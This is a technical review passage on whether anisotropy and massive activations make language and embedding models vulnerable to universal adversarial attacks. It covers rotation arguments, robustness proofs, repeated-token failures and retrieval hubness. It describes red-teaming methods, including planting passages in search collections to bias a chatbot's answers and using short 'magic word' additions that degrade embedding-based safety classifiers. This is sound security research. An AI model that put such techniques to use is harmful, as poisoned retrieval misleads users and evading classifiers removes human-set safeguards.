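A model can have attention sinks without massive activations, or massive activations with few sinks, and neither is necessary for predicting text well. Weakening massive activations somewhat can even help a model that is already trained. Shi and colleagues reduced their influence in Qwen3-4B without retraining it, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 53.8 to 54.3 percent.

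Running text attacks on the models in the table would be a good test of whether massive activations affect robustness, because the models were trained in mostly the same way and have similar perplexities. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text and what their activations looked like.

### The rotation argument

There is also reason to doubt that large coordinates are a weakness in themselves, because a vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and an engineer can change a model's internal axes without changing its outputs.

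Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors and so keeps all their lengths and angles. Multiplying by Q and then by its transpose Qᵀ leaves a vector as it was. Suppose an engineer replaces every representation x with xQ, and every weight matrix W that reads a representation with QᵀW. The two changes cancel:

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

Each block therefore computes the same result as before. The engineer also multiplies the weights that write to the representation by Q, so their outputs are in the new axes. If the engineer first moves RMSNorm's learned scaling factors into the neighbouring weights, RMSNorm causes no problem, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

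*SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem about transformers, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves for a Llama-style design that the rotated model gives identical outputs on every input sequence. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, which depends on the axes, so the engineer must rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent form with RMSNorm before rotating it, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

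*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) used such a rotation to remove outliers so that weights and activations could be stored with only 4 bits each, which is difficult when a few values are thousands of times larger than the rest. Its matrices spread each coordinate evenly over all dimensions. In four dimensions, for example, one such matrix turns (30, 0, 0, 0) into (15, 15, 15, 15), which also has length 30.

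The same thing happens in Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates. If a token has activations of 2,622 and 1,547 in two of them, the rotation divides each by √4,096, or 64, and adds or subtracts the results in every coordinate. All 4,096 values are then about 17 or 65 in size, apart from small contributions from the other coordinates. None is above 100, so the token no longer has any massive activations under the definition of Sun, Chen and colleagues.

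Yet the rotated model responds to every text exactly as the original does, so any text attack that works on one works equally well on the other. Since only one of the two models has outlier coordinates, large values in single coordinates cannot by themselves make a model easier to attack with text.

By contrast, the damage from setting a coordinate to zero depends on the axes. Zeroing one of two large coordinates removes much of the token's vector, but after the rotation, zeroing any one coordinate would remove only a tiny part of it. This damage is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles hostile text.

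The argument does not show that anisotropy in general is harmless. A rotation preserves the length of the mean vector and the principal variances, so average cosine and IsoScore do not change. If all representations share a dominant direction, they still share it in the new axes. The argument also does not apply to a model trained to avoid outliers, because that model would compute something different. Rounding also makes the rotated model's outputs differ from the original's, although Ashkboos and colleagues' 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99 percent of the original's accuracy on standard tasks.

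### Do massive activations make models more robust?

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that massive activations protect models. The argument starts from networks that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weights w and constant b computes w · x + b for input x, then applies ReLU. The points where w · x + b equals zero form a boundary, and the neuron is active on one side of it and outputs zero on the other. The boundaries of all neurons divide the input space into regions, and the network follows a single linear formula within each region. If an input lies close to many boundaries, a slight change can move it into a region with a different formula.

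Fahradyan and colleagues claim that massive activations move representations away from these boundaries. In symbols, x is the input to a layer, xₖ its massive entry, and x₋ₖ the same vector with that entry set to zero. The weights wᵢ of neuron i split in the same way into wᵢ,ₖ and wᵢ,₋ₖ. Their Proposition 3.1 makes two assumptions, for some number η between 0 and 1:

|x₋ₖ| < η |xₖ|

|wᵢ,ₖ| > η |wᵢ,₋ₖ| for every neuron i

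The massive entry must outweigh the rest of the vector, and every neuron must give that entry enough weight for the rest not to cancel it. The proposition then guarantees that x is more than a distance δ from every boundary in the layer if:

|xₖ| > maxᵢ (δ |wᵢ| + |bᵢ|) / (|wᵢ,ₖ| − η |wᵢ,₋ₖ|)

The proof bounds from below the distance from x to the boundary of neuron i, which is |wᵢ · x + bᵢ| / |wᵢ|. The massive entry contributes |wᵢ,ₖ| |xₖ| to the numerator. The other entries can cancel at most η |wᵢ,₋ₖ| |xₖ| of this, and the constant bᵢ can cancel at most |bᵢ|. The distance exceeds δ if what remains is greater than δ |wᵢ|, which gives the formula.

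Suppose η is 0.5, and a neuron without a constant has a weight of 0.6 on the massive entry and weights of total length 0.8 on the others. A distance of 1 then requires |xₖ| > 1 / (0.6 − 0.4), or 5. If the weights were 0.28 and 0.96 instead, the second assumption would fail, because 0.28 is less than 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. The proposition would then guarantee nothing, however large xₖ was. This assumption is demanding, because a single neuron with zero weight on coordinate k violates it for the whole layer.

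The proposition is compatible with the rotation argument. Rotating x and all the weights together doesn't change the distance to any boundary, so the protection would come from a large component along some direction, whether or not that direction is a coordinate axis.

A second theorem extends the result to a whole network. Small disturbances can grow through the layers, so the required activation grows too. If α is the norm of the largest weight matrix, the theorem multiplies δ by (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) at layer ℓ. With α = 1, that is a factor of 2,048 at layer 12.

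Neither result covers attention or normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that no coordinate can exceed √d after RMSNorm. In Llama 2 7B, an activation of 2,622 therefore reaches the next block as at most 64, and making it ten times larger would hardly change that. The proposition's central step, making xₖ as large as necessary, is therefore impossible in such a model. Dividing by a very large length also shrinks any small disturbance in the other coordinates, which might protect the model, but it shrinks the useful information in those coordinates just as much.

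### Robustness during training

Fahradyan and colleagues first trained small image and text networks, including transformers, and measured their robustness during training. They also measured local complexity, the number of neuron boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of an input. Large activations appeared as local complexity fell and the networks became harder to attack. This also happened in networks without attention, so massive activations are not unique to transformers.

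The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Their attack added small changes directly to the embeddings of the input tokens, and they measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. In Pythia 1.4B, this adversarial accuracy rose and local complexity fell at about the time the largest activations grew. Other sizes showed the same trend.

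The timing is suggestive, but many other properties of a model change during pretraining, including ordinary accuracy. A prediction counts as robust only if it was correct before the attack, so adversarial accuracy can rise simply because the model is learning. This explanation is less likely for the small image networks, where robustness came long after accuracy had levelled off, than for Pythia, where robustness came relatively early.

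It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the three largest activations and averaged over tokens, and in Pythia they found large values at every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at a few tokens in Llama 2. Fahradyan and colleagues mention this difference and leave open whether models like Llama 2 gain robustness in the same way.

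### The suppression test

To get stronger evidence of causation, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in trained models to zero and attacked the models again. This also lowered accuracy, so they reported the share of predictions, correct or not, that stayed the same under attack. The small GPT in the table was trained on Shakespeare's texts, and ViT Tiny is an image transformer.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (percent) | Unchanged under attack (percent) | Local complexity |
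|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | None | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| Small GPT | Top 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| Small GPT | Random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Top 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,518 |
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Top 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |

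Removing the largest activations made every model's predictions much less stable and raised its local complexity, while removing random ones changed both only slightly. This is evidence against the idea that attackers exploit massive activations, because removing them should then have made predictions more stable.

But the random activations are a weak control, because removing them barely harmed the models, while removing the top ones cut the small GPT's accuracy by more than half. Any damage that severe might make a model less certain of its predictions and make them easier to flip. A better control would damage the model equally but leave the massive activations intact. Without one, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the distance to the boundaries and how much from general damage.

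The activations also gave Pythia 160M little protection, if any. With all of them in place, more than 93 percent of its predictions still changed under attack.

These attacks also differ from universal triggers. In the training experiments, changes to the embeddings were limited to 0.01 for the small GPT and 0.001 for Pythia 160M. Replacing one token with another would usually move the embedding much further, and an attacker who can only send text cannot make changes that small. The attack also computed a new change for each input. A network could resist tiny changes around every input and still be misled on most of them by a single short text.

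### Changing massive activations through the input

An attacker who sends text to a model has limited control over its massive activations. In a model with one-directional attention, the first token's representation cannot depend on later tokens, so adding a suffix cannot change the massive activation there. In many chat systems the first token is a fixed start marker, so adding text at the front of the request would not change it either. The attacker can still affect how later tokens attend to the sink, or create massive activations at other positions.

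Creating new massive activations does not necessarily mislead a model. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 models that take both images and text, ten of which formed massive activations at some of the positions that represent the image. In nine of these ten, changing each pixel by no more than 1/255 of its range, which is invisible to the eye, could create or remove such activations. In one case, the ratio of the largest activation to the median rose from 204 to 19,628. The models' answers to yes-or-no questions nevertheless stayed the same in 93 to 100 percent of attempts.

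This shows that an outsider can switch massive activations on and off through the input, usually without changing the answer. The massive activation at the first text token stayed in place throughout, which may be why the models kept working. The attack was not designed to change the answers, so the result doesn't show that the models resist attacks that are.

In one case, text does cause a failure through this mechanism. Some language models, when told to repeat a single word many times, eventually produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the circuit behind attention sinks. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later layer respond to the mark by adding very large values. But the first attention layer can't distinguish a long run of identical tokens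 from a lone token at the start, so it marks the repeated tokens too, and they become sinks that draw attention away from the rest of the input. Researchers have proposed that jailbreak suffixes also capture attention, though not necessarily through this circuit.

Yona and colleagues confirmed the role of these neurons by switching them off, which greatly reduced the large values at the repeated tokens. They also found that some sequences without exact repetition activated the same circuit, so a filter for repeated words alone would miss some cases. A targeted correction to the model mostly prevented the failure without harming performance on other tasks.

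This is the best evidence that massive activations can be part of a weakness that text can trigger. However, the failure came from long, unusual inputs, and Yona and colleagues did not test whether one short addition would disrupt many ordinary requests, as a universal attack would. The weakness lies in how the model detects its first token, so a rotation that removed the large coordinates would still leave the model making the same mistake on the same text.

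## When can one change work on every input?

The success of an attack depends on which changes to a representation alter the output. Measures of anisotropy don't capture this, because they describe only where the representations lie. They therefore can't confirm the argument that, if all representations share a dominant direction, an attacker can shift any of them along it and cause the same failure on every input. The rotation argument doesn't show whether this is true either.

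### A linear classifier with even and uneven inputs

The simplest example is a classifier that takes the dot product of an input x and a fixed vector w of length 1, and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. Suppose each input has 768 coordinates of independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the inputs perfectly isotropic. The score w · x then has a standard normal distribution, so 99.7 percent of the positive scores are below 3. An attacker can subtract 3w from every input:

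w · (x − 3w) = w · x − 3

This one shift turns 99.7 percent of the positives into negatives, although its length is only 3 and a typical input has length 27.7. Isotropy does not prevent this. A random shift of the same length changes the score by only about 0.11, because it is nearly perpendicular to w. It flips about 9 percent of the positives if it lowers the score, and none if it raises it.

The shift against w does not flip inputs that are already negative, which need the opposite shift. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) therefore distinguishes a universal vector from a universal direction, along which the attacker may move either way. A vector that flips only one class can still be a serious threat, for instance when an attacker only wants to get past a filter.

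Now add the same large vector m to every input. The average cosine rises to 0.5 if m has length 27.7, and to 0.99 if it has length 276. The classifier needs to subtract w · m from its score to keep the threshold in the right place, which training can achieve by adjusting the bias. The attack then gives:

w · (x + m − 3w) − w · m = w · x − 3

Every decision and the effect of the shift are the same as before, so the offset has neither created nor removed the weakness. Shifting the inputs along m has little effect unless m is aligned with w, which is unlikely in 768 dimensions.

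Concentrated variance can matter, but not in the way the argument suggests. In the table, the offsets are perpendicular to w, and the last two columns show the percentage of positives that a shift of length 3 can flip.

| Inputs | Average cosine | IsoScore | Shift against w | Shift along the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even noise | 0 | 1 | 99.7 | No such direction |
| Offset of length 27.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.7 | 0 |
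| Offset of length 276 | 0.99 | 1 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 30 at right angles to w | 0 | 0.003 | 99.7 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 30 along w | 0 | 0.003 | 8 | 8 |

In the last row, the dominant direction determines the label, and the attack mostly fails. The large variance puts most inputs far from the threshold, so an attacker would need a shift of length 90 to flip 99.7 percent of the positives.

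In such cases, experimenters who limit attacks to a percentage of input length could easily conclude, wrongly, that anisotropic inputs are much easier to attack. The classifier is no more sensitive than before, but the offset makes the inputs longer, so a shift of length 3 falls from 11 percent of the typical input length to 1 percent with the largest offset in the table.

### When gradients agree

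A deep network has no single w. Near each input, the gradient ∇f(x) takes its place. It points in the direction in which the score f rises fastest, and a small shift v changes the score by about ∇f(x) · v. To flip a positive input, the shift must roughly satisfy:

−g(x) · v ≥ f(x) / |∇f(x)|

Here g(x) is the gradient scaled to length 1. The right-hand side, called the margin, approximates the distance from x to the decision boundary. One shift can flip the predictions for many inputs if their margins are small and their gradients point in similar directions.

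In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) used this condition to derive lower bounds on the share of inputs an attacker can flip. The bounds depend on the margins, on how well the attack direction aligns with the gradients, and on how smoothly the gradients vary. The spread of the inputs affects the bounds only through these quantities.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already measured this kind of agreement in their original study of image networks. For each image, they computed the shortest perturbation that changed its label, a vector perpendicular to the nearby decision boundary. They then computed the singular values of these vectors, which measure how concentrated they are in a few directions. The values fell off much faster than for random vectors, so most of the vectors lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random vector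 from the top 100 directions changed 38 percent of labels on new images, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space.

The same study tested a shared offset directly. Natural images have a mean far from zero, and the researchers tried the average image as a perturbation. At comparable lengths, it changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation, so the component that all images shared was not the one that fooled this network.

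Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, extended the idea to hidden layers. They used the Jacobian J(x), a matrix that records how each entry of a layer's output responds to each entry of the input. In its simplest form, their method looks for the vector v of a given length that maximises the total disturbance over a set of images:

|J(x₁) v|² + |J(x₂) v|² + … + |J(xₙ) v|²

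The solution is the top singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. A perturbation computed from only 64 images changed 60 percent of the labels that the network VGG-19 gave to 50,000 images. Such a small sample is enough only if sensitive directions are similar across images.

However, a perturbation that disturbs a layer more strongly does not necessarily change more labels. In the related network VGG-16, a perturbation computed from a layer with a top singular value of 6,283 changed 50 percent of labels, while one from a layer with a value of 1,166 changed 52 percent. Likewise, a large movement along a dominant direction in a language model may not change its output much.

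*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) studies networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. It proves that, for a simplified objective, the best universal direction is the top eigenvector of a matrix built from the gradients at many inputs. A similar calculation finds the dominant directions of a set of representations, but a dominant direction in the representations does not imply one in the gradients, or vice versa.

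### Curved boundaries

In their follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that if the perpendiculars to the decision boundaries lie near a q-dimensional subspace and the boundaries are locally flat, there is a universal perturbation whose required length grows with √q. Random noise needs a length that grows with √d, where d is the full number of dimensions. But for deep networks, q was too large for this result to explain why such small perturbations work, so agreement among gradients is not the whole explanation.

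Curvature was the missing factor. If the boundary bends around an input like the wall of a bowl, even a sideways shift can cross it. The researchers used 100 images and a small network called LeNet to look for directions along which the boundary bends this way near many images at once. Random vectors from these directions changed nearly 85 percent of labels on new images, more than vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars did.

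Dohmatob and colleagues analyse an extreme case, in which one class fills a ball evenly and everything outside belongs to the other class. The inputs are isotropic, and the gradients point in every direction. By their bound, in 768 dimensions, moving every point by the same vector pushes more than 99 percent of them out of the ball, if the vector is a quarter of the radius long. The vector can point in any direction. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just below its surface, and a fixed shift is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to nearly every point. If the radius is 1, Pythagoras' theorem puts a shifted surface point about √(1 + 0.25²), or 1.03, from the centre, which is outside the ball. A universal attack can therefore exist without a dominant direction in either the inputs or the gradients.

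### Trained networks on evenly spread inputs

The classifiers in these examples were not trained, but *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that training does not always make a network safe when its inputs are isotropic. In 768 dimensions, the paper's example has 768 inputs of length 27.7, all at right angles to one another and half of them labelled positive. Two small ReLU networks, each with one neuron per input, label all of them correctly.

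In the first network, each neuron has a negative constant that keeps it switched off unless the input is close to its own. An attacker needs a shift of at least 13.9 to flip even one label. In the second, the constants are zero, so each input sits at the threshold of every neuron but its own. One shift can slightly switch on all 384 neurons of the opposite class, which together outweigh the one correct neuron. A shift of length 2.8 flips all 384 positives, and a matching shift flips the negatives. Both networks have the same inputs, so the difference cannot come from the inputs' isotropy.

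Training favours the second kind of network because it needs smaller weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that when a two-layer ReLU network trains to convergence on a small set of nearly perpendicular inputs, an attacker can flip its classification of every training example with a single vector, subtracted from positives and added to negatives. For random d-dimensional inputs, the theorem covers only about √d examples. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples drawn uniformly from a sphere, one short vector still flipped the classification of all the examples closest to the boundary, which made up at least 92 percent of the total. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the theory to inputs that form clusters.

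These networks are far simpler than transformers, but they show that isotropic inputs don't rule out universal attacks. Evidence also suggests that training can remove the agreement between attack directions. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that the attack directions for individual images lay mostly in a small subspace in ordinary image networks, but had no shared direction in networks trained on attacked images.

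The theory also suggests how an offset might become a weakness. The universal vector of Vardi and colleagues is proportional to:

y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

Each y is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. If every input contains the same vector m, each positive example adds m to the sum and each negative one subtracts it, so m cancels out only when the classes are balanced. The theorem does not cover inputs with a large offset, so this only suggests that anisotropy could influence the attack direction through training.

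### Fixed shifts inside a language model

Researchers can test directly whether one shift affects all of a language model's inputs alike. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. For each dataset, they averaged the difference between the model's activations with answers that showed the behaviour and with answers that did not. They then added the resulting vector in one middle layer and measured whether the model's preference moved towards the behaviour.

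The preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the test prompts, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. The vectors worked better on datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. All the datasets used the same model and layer, so the model's general anisotropy is unlikely to explain why some vectors were so much more reliable than others.

Braun and colleagues did not design these vectors as attacks, and an attacker could search for a more reliable one. Still, the experiment shows that a shared component in the representations does not guarantee that a fixed shift has the same effect on every input. Chat models may well have directions with a consistent effect, and the refusal direction is the best-known candidate, but researchers have to establish this by measuring the effect on the output.

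### Where an offset can matter

A shared offset in the output vectors, which the model uses to score the tokens, does not affect its predictions. Adding a vector c to every output vector adds the same number, c · h, to every score, where h is the final representation. The softmax raises e to each score and divides by the sum of the results, so the added number multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. For example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities (67, 24 and 9 percent) as scores of 2, 1 and 0.

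Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that subtracting the mean output vector also leaves the loss and its gradients unchanged. They subtract it because an offset can make the scores very large, and computers round large numbers more coarsely. Suppose one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have 128. Its probability should be 14.2 percent, but if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128, it becomes 9.1 percent. In models with 16 to 221 million parameters, removing the offset made training more stable at high learning rates. The offset is therefore a problem in training, but an attacker can exploit only the rounding errors it causes.

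An engineer can multiply the final representations by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, and keep the model's probabilities the same by adjusting the output vectors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked this numerically in 100 random cases, and the probabilities never differed by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Such a matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. As long as every direction has some variance, the engineer could make all the variances equal, which would raise the IsoScore to 1, and the model would still respond to every text as before. Uneven variance in the final representation therefore cannot by itself make a model easier to attack with text. This does not work in earlier layers, because stretching a vector changes what the normalisation steps do to it.

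Those steps do respond to an offset. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so an offset with the same value in every coordinate disappears completely. It also removes differences in scale. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), which produce practically the same output. For other offsets, the effect follows from a formula in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025). If x̃ is the vector after subtracting the average, and v is a small shift whose own coordinates average zero, then:

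change in output ≈ (√d / |x̃|) × (part of v perpendicular to x̃)

If even noise in 768 dimensions has an offset of length 276 whose coordinates average zero, the whole vector has length 277, so the factor is 27.7 / 277, or 0.1. A shift of length 3 at right angles to the offset shrinks to 0.3. As with massive activations, the part of the vector that distinguishes one input from another shrinks by the same factor, from 27.7 to 2.8. A later layer with weights ten times as large would restore both.

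A shift of length 3 along the offset shrinks much more, to about 0.03, because the shift is nearly parallel to the vector and normalisation removes the parallel part. In this example, the dominant direction is the worst choice for an attacker who can only make small shifts. Cancelling most of the offset would have a large effect, because normalisation would then amplify everything else about tenfold, but it would take a shift about ten times as long as the part of the vector that differs between inputs.

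The shrinking may not last in a trained model either. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that the attention and feed-forward blocks must add larger vectors to affect a representation with a large norm. An attacker's text acts through the same blocks, so the shifts it causes may also grow.

An offset matters most when the output is a similarity score between whole vectors. Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0), and two documents have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their cosines with the query are 0.95 and 0.71, so the first document ranks higher. Adding (0, 3) to all three vectors leaves the first cosine at 0.95 but raises the second to 0.997, which reverses the ranking. A classifier could correct for the offset with its bias term, but cosine similarity has no bias term. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*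 (2026) makes the related point that cosines can change even when a linear transformation preserves all the information in the vectors. The argument from anisotropy is most plausible for search systems, where a document whose vector lies close to the shared direction may be similar to a large share of queries.

### What evidence would show that anisotropy causes vulnerability

Researchers could begin by shifting one model's representations by the same length along the mean, the top principal directions, the directions to which the output is most sensitive, and random directions, then counting the failures in each case. If anisotropy is the weakness, shifts along the mean or the top principal directions should cause nearly as many failures as shifts along the most sensitive ones. Researchers would then have to check whether successful universal triggers also move the representations in the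 most damaging directions, since text may be unable to produce those shifts.

To show that anisotropy makes models easier to attack universally, researchers would also have to train models that differ in anisotropy but match in data and accuracy, then attack each one from scratch with the same effort.

Attacks made separately for each input would serve as a control. If the more isotropic models showed the same improvement against these attacks as against universal ones, they would simply be more robust in general. The researchers should also train models with an equally strict penalty that leaves the anisotropy in place, because almost any constraint on training might make the gradients smaller or less alike.

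## Text embedding models and retrieval

The link between anisotropy and universal attacks has the most support in search systems built on text embedding models. A shared offset in the embeddings can change how these systems rank documents. Adding one document to the collection can be enough to exploit this, if its vector lies close to those of many queries, so an attacker doesn't have to alter anyone's query.

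### Hubs in search systems

A search system often returns the ten passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Many chatbots look up passages this way and add them to the prompt before answering, so a planted passage can also influence the answers.

A hub is a vector that is unusually similar to a large share of the other vectors. Hubs can arise without an attacker. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) counted how often several systems returned each video in a collection for text searches. A few videos came up extremely often, and others never did.

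An attacker can make a much stronger hub than the natural ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 100 random queries to create an image that a search system ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub. A hub made of text may be much weaker, because text changes one token at a time, while an attacker can adjust an image's pixels almost continuously.

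*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) distinguishes universal hubs, which appear in results for nearly all queries, from domain-specific hubs, which appear for queries on one topic. Defenders can also use hubness, which *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) treats as a warning sign when new documents enter a collection.

### A text on the mean direction

A simple calculation illustrates how an offset could help a hub. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and a component a along the mean direction. The rest of each vector points in a random direction at right angles to the mean. Two unrelated texts then have only the shared component in common:

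similarity of unrelated texts ≈ a²

A query and the passage that answers it also resemble each other in the rest of their vectors. If r is the cosine between those remaining parts, then:

similarity of a query and its match = a² + (1 − a²)r

Now suppose an attacker adds a text whose vector points exactly along the mean direction. Its similarity to every query is a, which is larger than a² because a is less than 1. The attacker's text outranks the true match when:

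a > a² + (1 − a²)r

Subtracting a² from both sides leaves a(1 − a) on the left and (1 − a)(1 + a)r on the right, so the condition becomes:

r < a / (1 + a)

The limit is 0.457 for a = 0.84 and 0.375 for a = 0.6. If a query's match has an r of 0.4, the hub scores higher than the match when a = 0.84 (0.84 against 0.82) and lower when a = 0.6 (0.60 against 0.62).

A larger offset therefore helps the hub, but the limit never reaches 0.5, so a passage with an r of 0.5 or more always outranks the hub. The hub also has to beat chance resemblances. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 8.8 million unrelated passages would have an r of about 0.19, so the hub outranks all of them only if a is above roughly 0.23. Subtracting the mean from every vector would set a to 0 and remove the hub's advantage.

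Real models have offsets of this size. In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the average similarity between unrelated Wikipedia entries, and between each entry and a simplified version of it. The last three columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

| Model | Unrelated entries | Entry and simplified version | a | Limit on r | r of simplified version |
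|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

Similarities between unrelated texts range from 0.36 to 0.81, but r is about 0.85 in all five models. The models with large offsets therefore match an entry to its simplified version about as well as the others, and a hub on the mean direction would rank below the simplified version in every case. Search queries usually resemble their answers less closely than this, so a hub would have a better chance of outranking the answer.

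The attacker also needs a text that produces the right vector. Liang and colleagues searched for short additions that would move any text towards the mean direction. In sentence-t5-base, the best addition raised the average similarity to other texts from 0.71 to 0.79, out of a possible 0.84. In e5-base-v2, which has almost the same offset, the best addition raised it only from 0.69 to 0.71, out of a possible 0.83. A large offset therefore doesn't guarantee that a short addition can exploit it. Even so, Liang and colleagues found that additions that move inputs towards the mean direction can make embedding-based safety classifiers much less accurate.

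### Planting passages in a search collection

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested how easily an attacker could get planted passages into the results of nine retrieval models. The attacker knows the model's weights but cannot change the model or read the collection of 8.8 million passages. Each planted passage starts with a message the attacker wants to spread, followed by text that moves the passage's vector. The success rate is the share of queries for which at least one planted passage reaches the top ten.

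For queries with vectors q₁ to qₙ, the average dot product with a planted passage p is:

(q₁ · p + … + qₙ · p) / n = q̄ · p

Here q̄ is the mean of the query vectors. For a passage vector p of a given length, the average similarity to the queries is highest when p points along q̄. Such a passage is the hub from the calculation above, except that the mean is over the targeted queries instead of all texts. Queries on one topic share a component even in a model whose embeddings are isotropic overall. If the average cosine between these queries is 0.36, a passage whose vector points along their mean has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to each of them.

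Ben-Tov and Sharif first targeted single queries that the attacker knew in advance. A passage made for one query ranked first for that query every time, in all nine models.

They then targeted eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter, using half of the queries on each topic to make the passages and the other half to test them. The models differed widely. One passage per topic reached the top ten for 43 percent of queries in E5 (e5-base-v2 in the previous table) and 12 percent in MiniLM, a smaller model.

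Finally, they targeted queries on all subjects, which comes closest to a universal attack. In most models, a single passage reached the top ten for 0 percent of the test queries. With 100 passages, the success rate was 9.5 percent in E5 and 0.9 percent in MiniLM.

The calculation helps explain why a single passage could not work on every query even in E5, despite its large offset. Ben-Tov and Sharif list the search results for two example queries, whose best genuine passages had similarities of 0.905 and 0.859 in E5. Given E5's average similarity of 0.69 for unrelated texts, these give r values of about 0.69 and 0.54. Both are above the limit of 0.45, so a hub on the mean direction, with a similarity of 0.83, would rank below both passages.

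A small offset also doesn't protect a model from attacks on a single topic. In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that looks up passages with MiniLM. They then added ten passages critical of Harry Potter, made using queries from the earlier experiments. At least one of these passages was among the top three results for 65 percent of 20 questions, and 35 percent of the chatbot's answers became negative about him.

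### Anisotropy and success rates

Ben-Tov and Sharif looked to embedding geometry to explain the gap between E5 and MiniLM. Random pairs of texts had high similarities in E5 but not in MiniLM. Across the models that rank by cosine similarity, attacks tended to succeed more often where random texts were more similar. They suggest that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries that spread over a wider region.

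E5 is far easier to attack than MiniLM even when the attacker does not have to find text that produces the ideal vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif showed this by simulating a perfect attack, which adds those vectors directly to the collection. With 100 vectors and queries on all subjects, it succeeded for 47 percent of queries in E5 and 1.3 percent in MiniLM. Real passages achieved only about a fifth of the possible success rate in E5, so the difficulty of finding text made the gap between the models smaller.

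However, this doesn't isolate the effect of the offset, because E5 and MiniLM may also differ in how far genuine passages lie from their queries. An ideal vector succeeds more often when that distance is larger, which corresponds to a lower r.

The published results allow a rough comparison of eight models that rank by cosine similarity, including three newer ones that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested separately. The table's second column gives the average similarity between the attacker's message and 50 random queries, which indicates how similar unrelated texts are. The third column gives the success rate of a crude attack on a single query, which copies the query into the passage. The last gives the success rate of ten computed passages per topic.

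| Model | Similarity of message and queries | Copied query (percent) | Ten passages per topic (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 59 | 70 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 57 | 45 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.37 | 47 | 53 |
| Stella | 0.20 | 80 | 20 |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 90 | 79 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.13 | 100 | 43 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 33 | 38 |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 33 | 27 |

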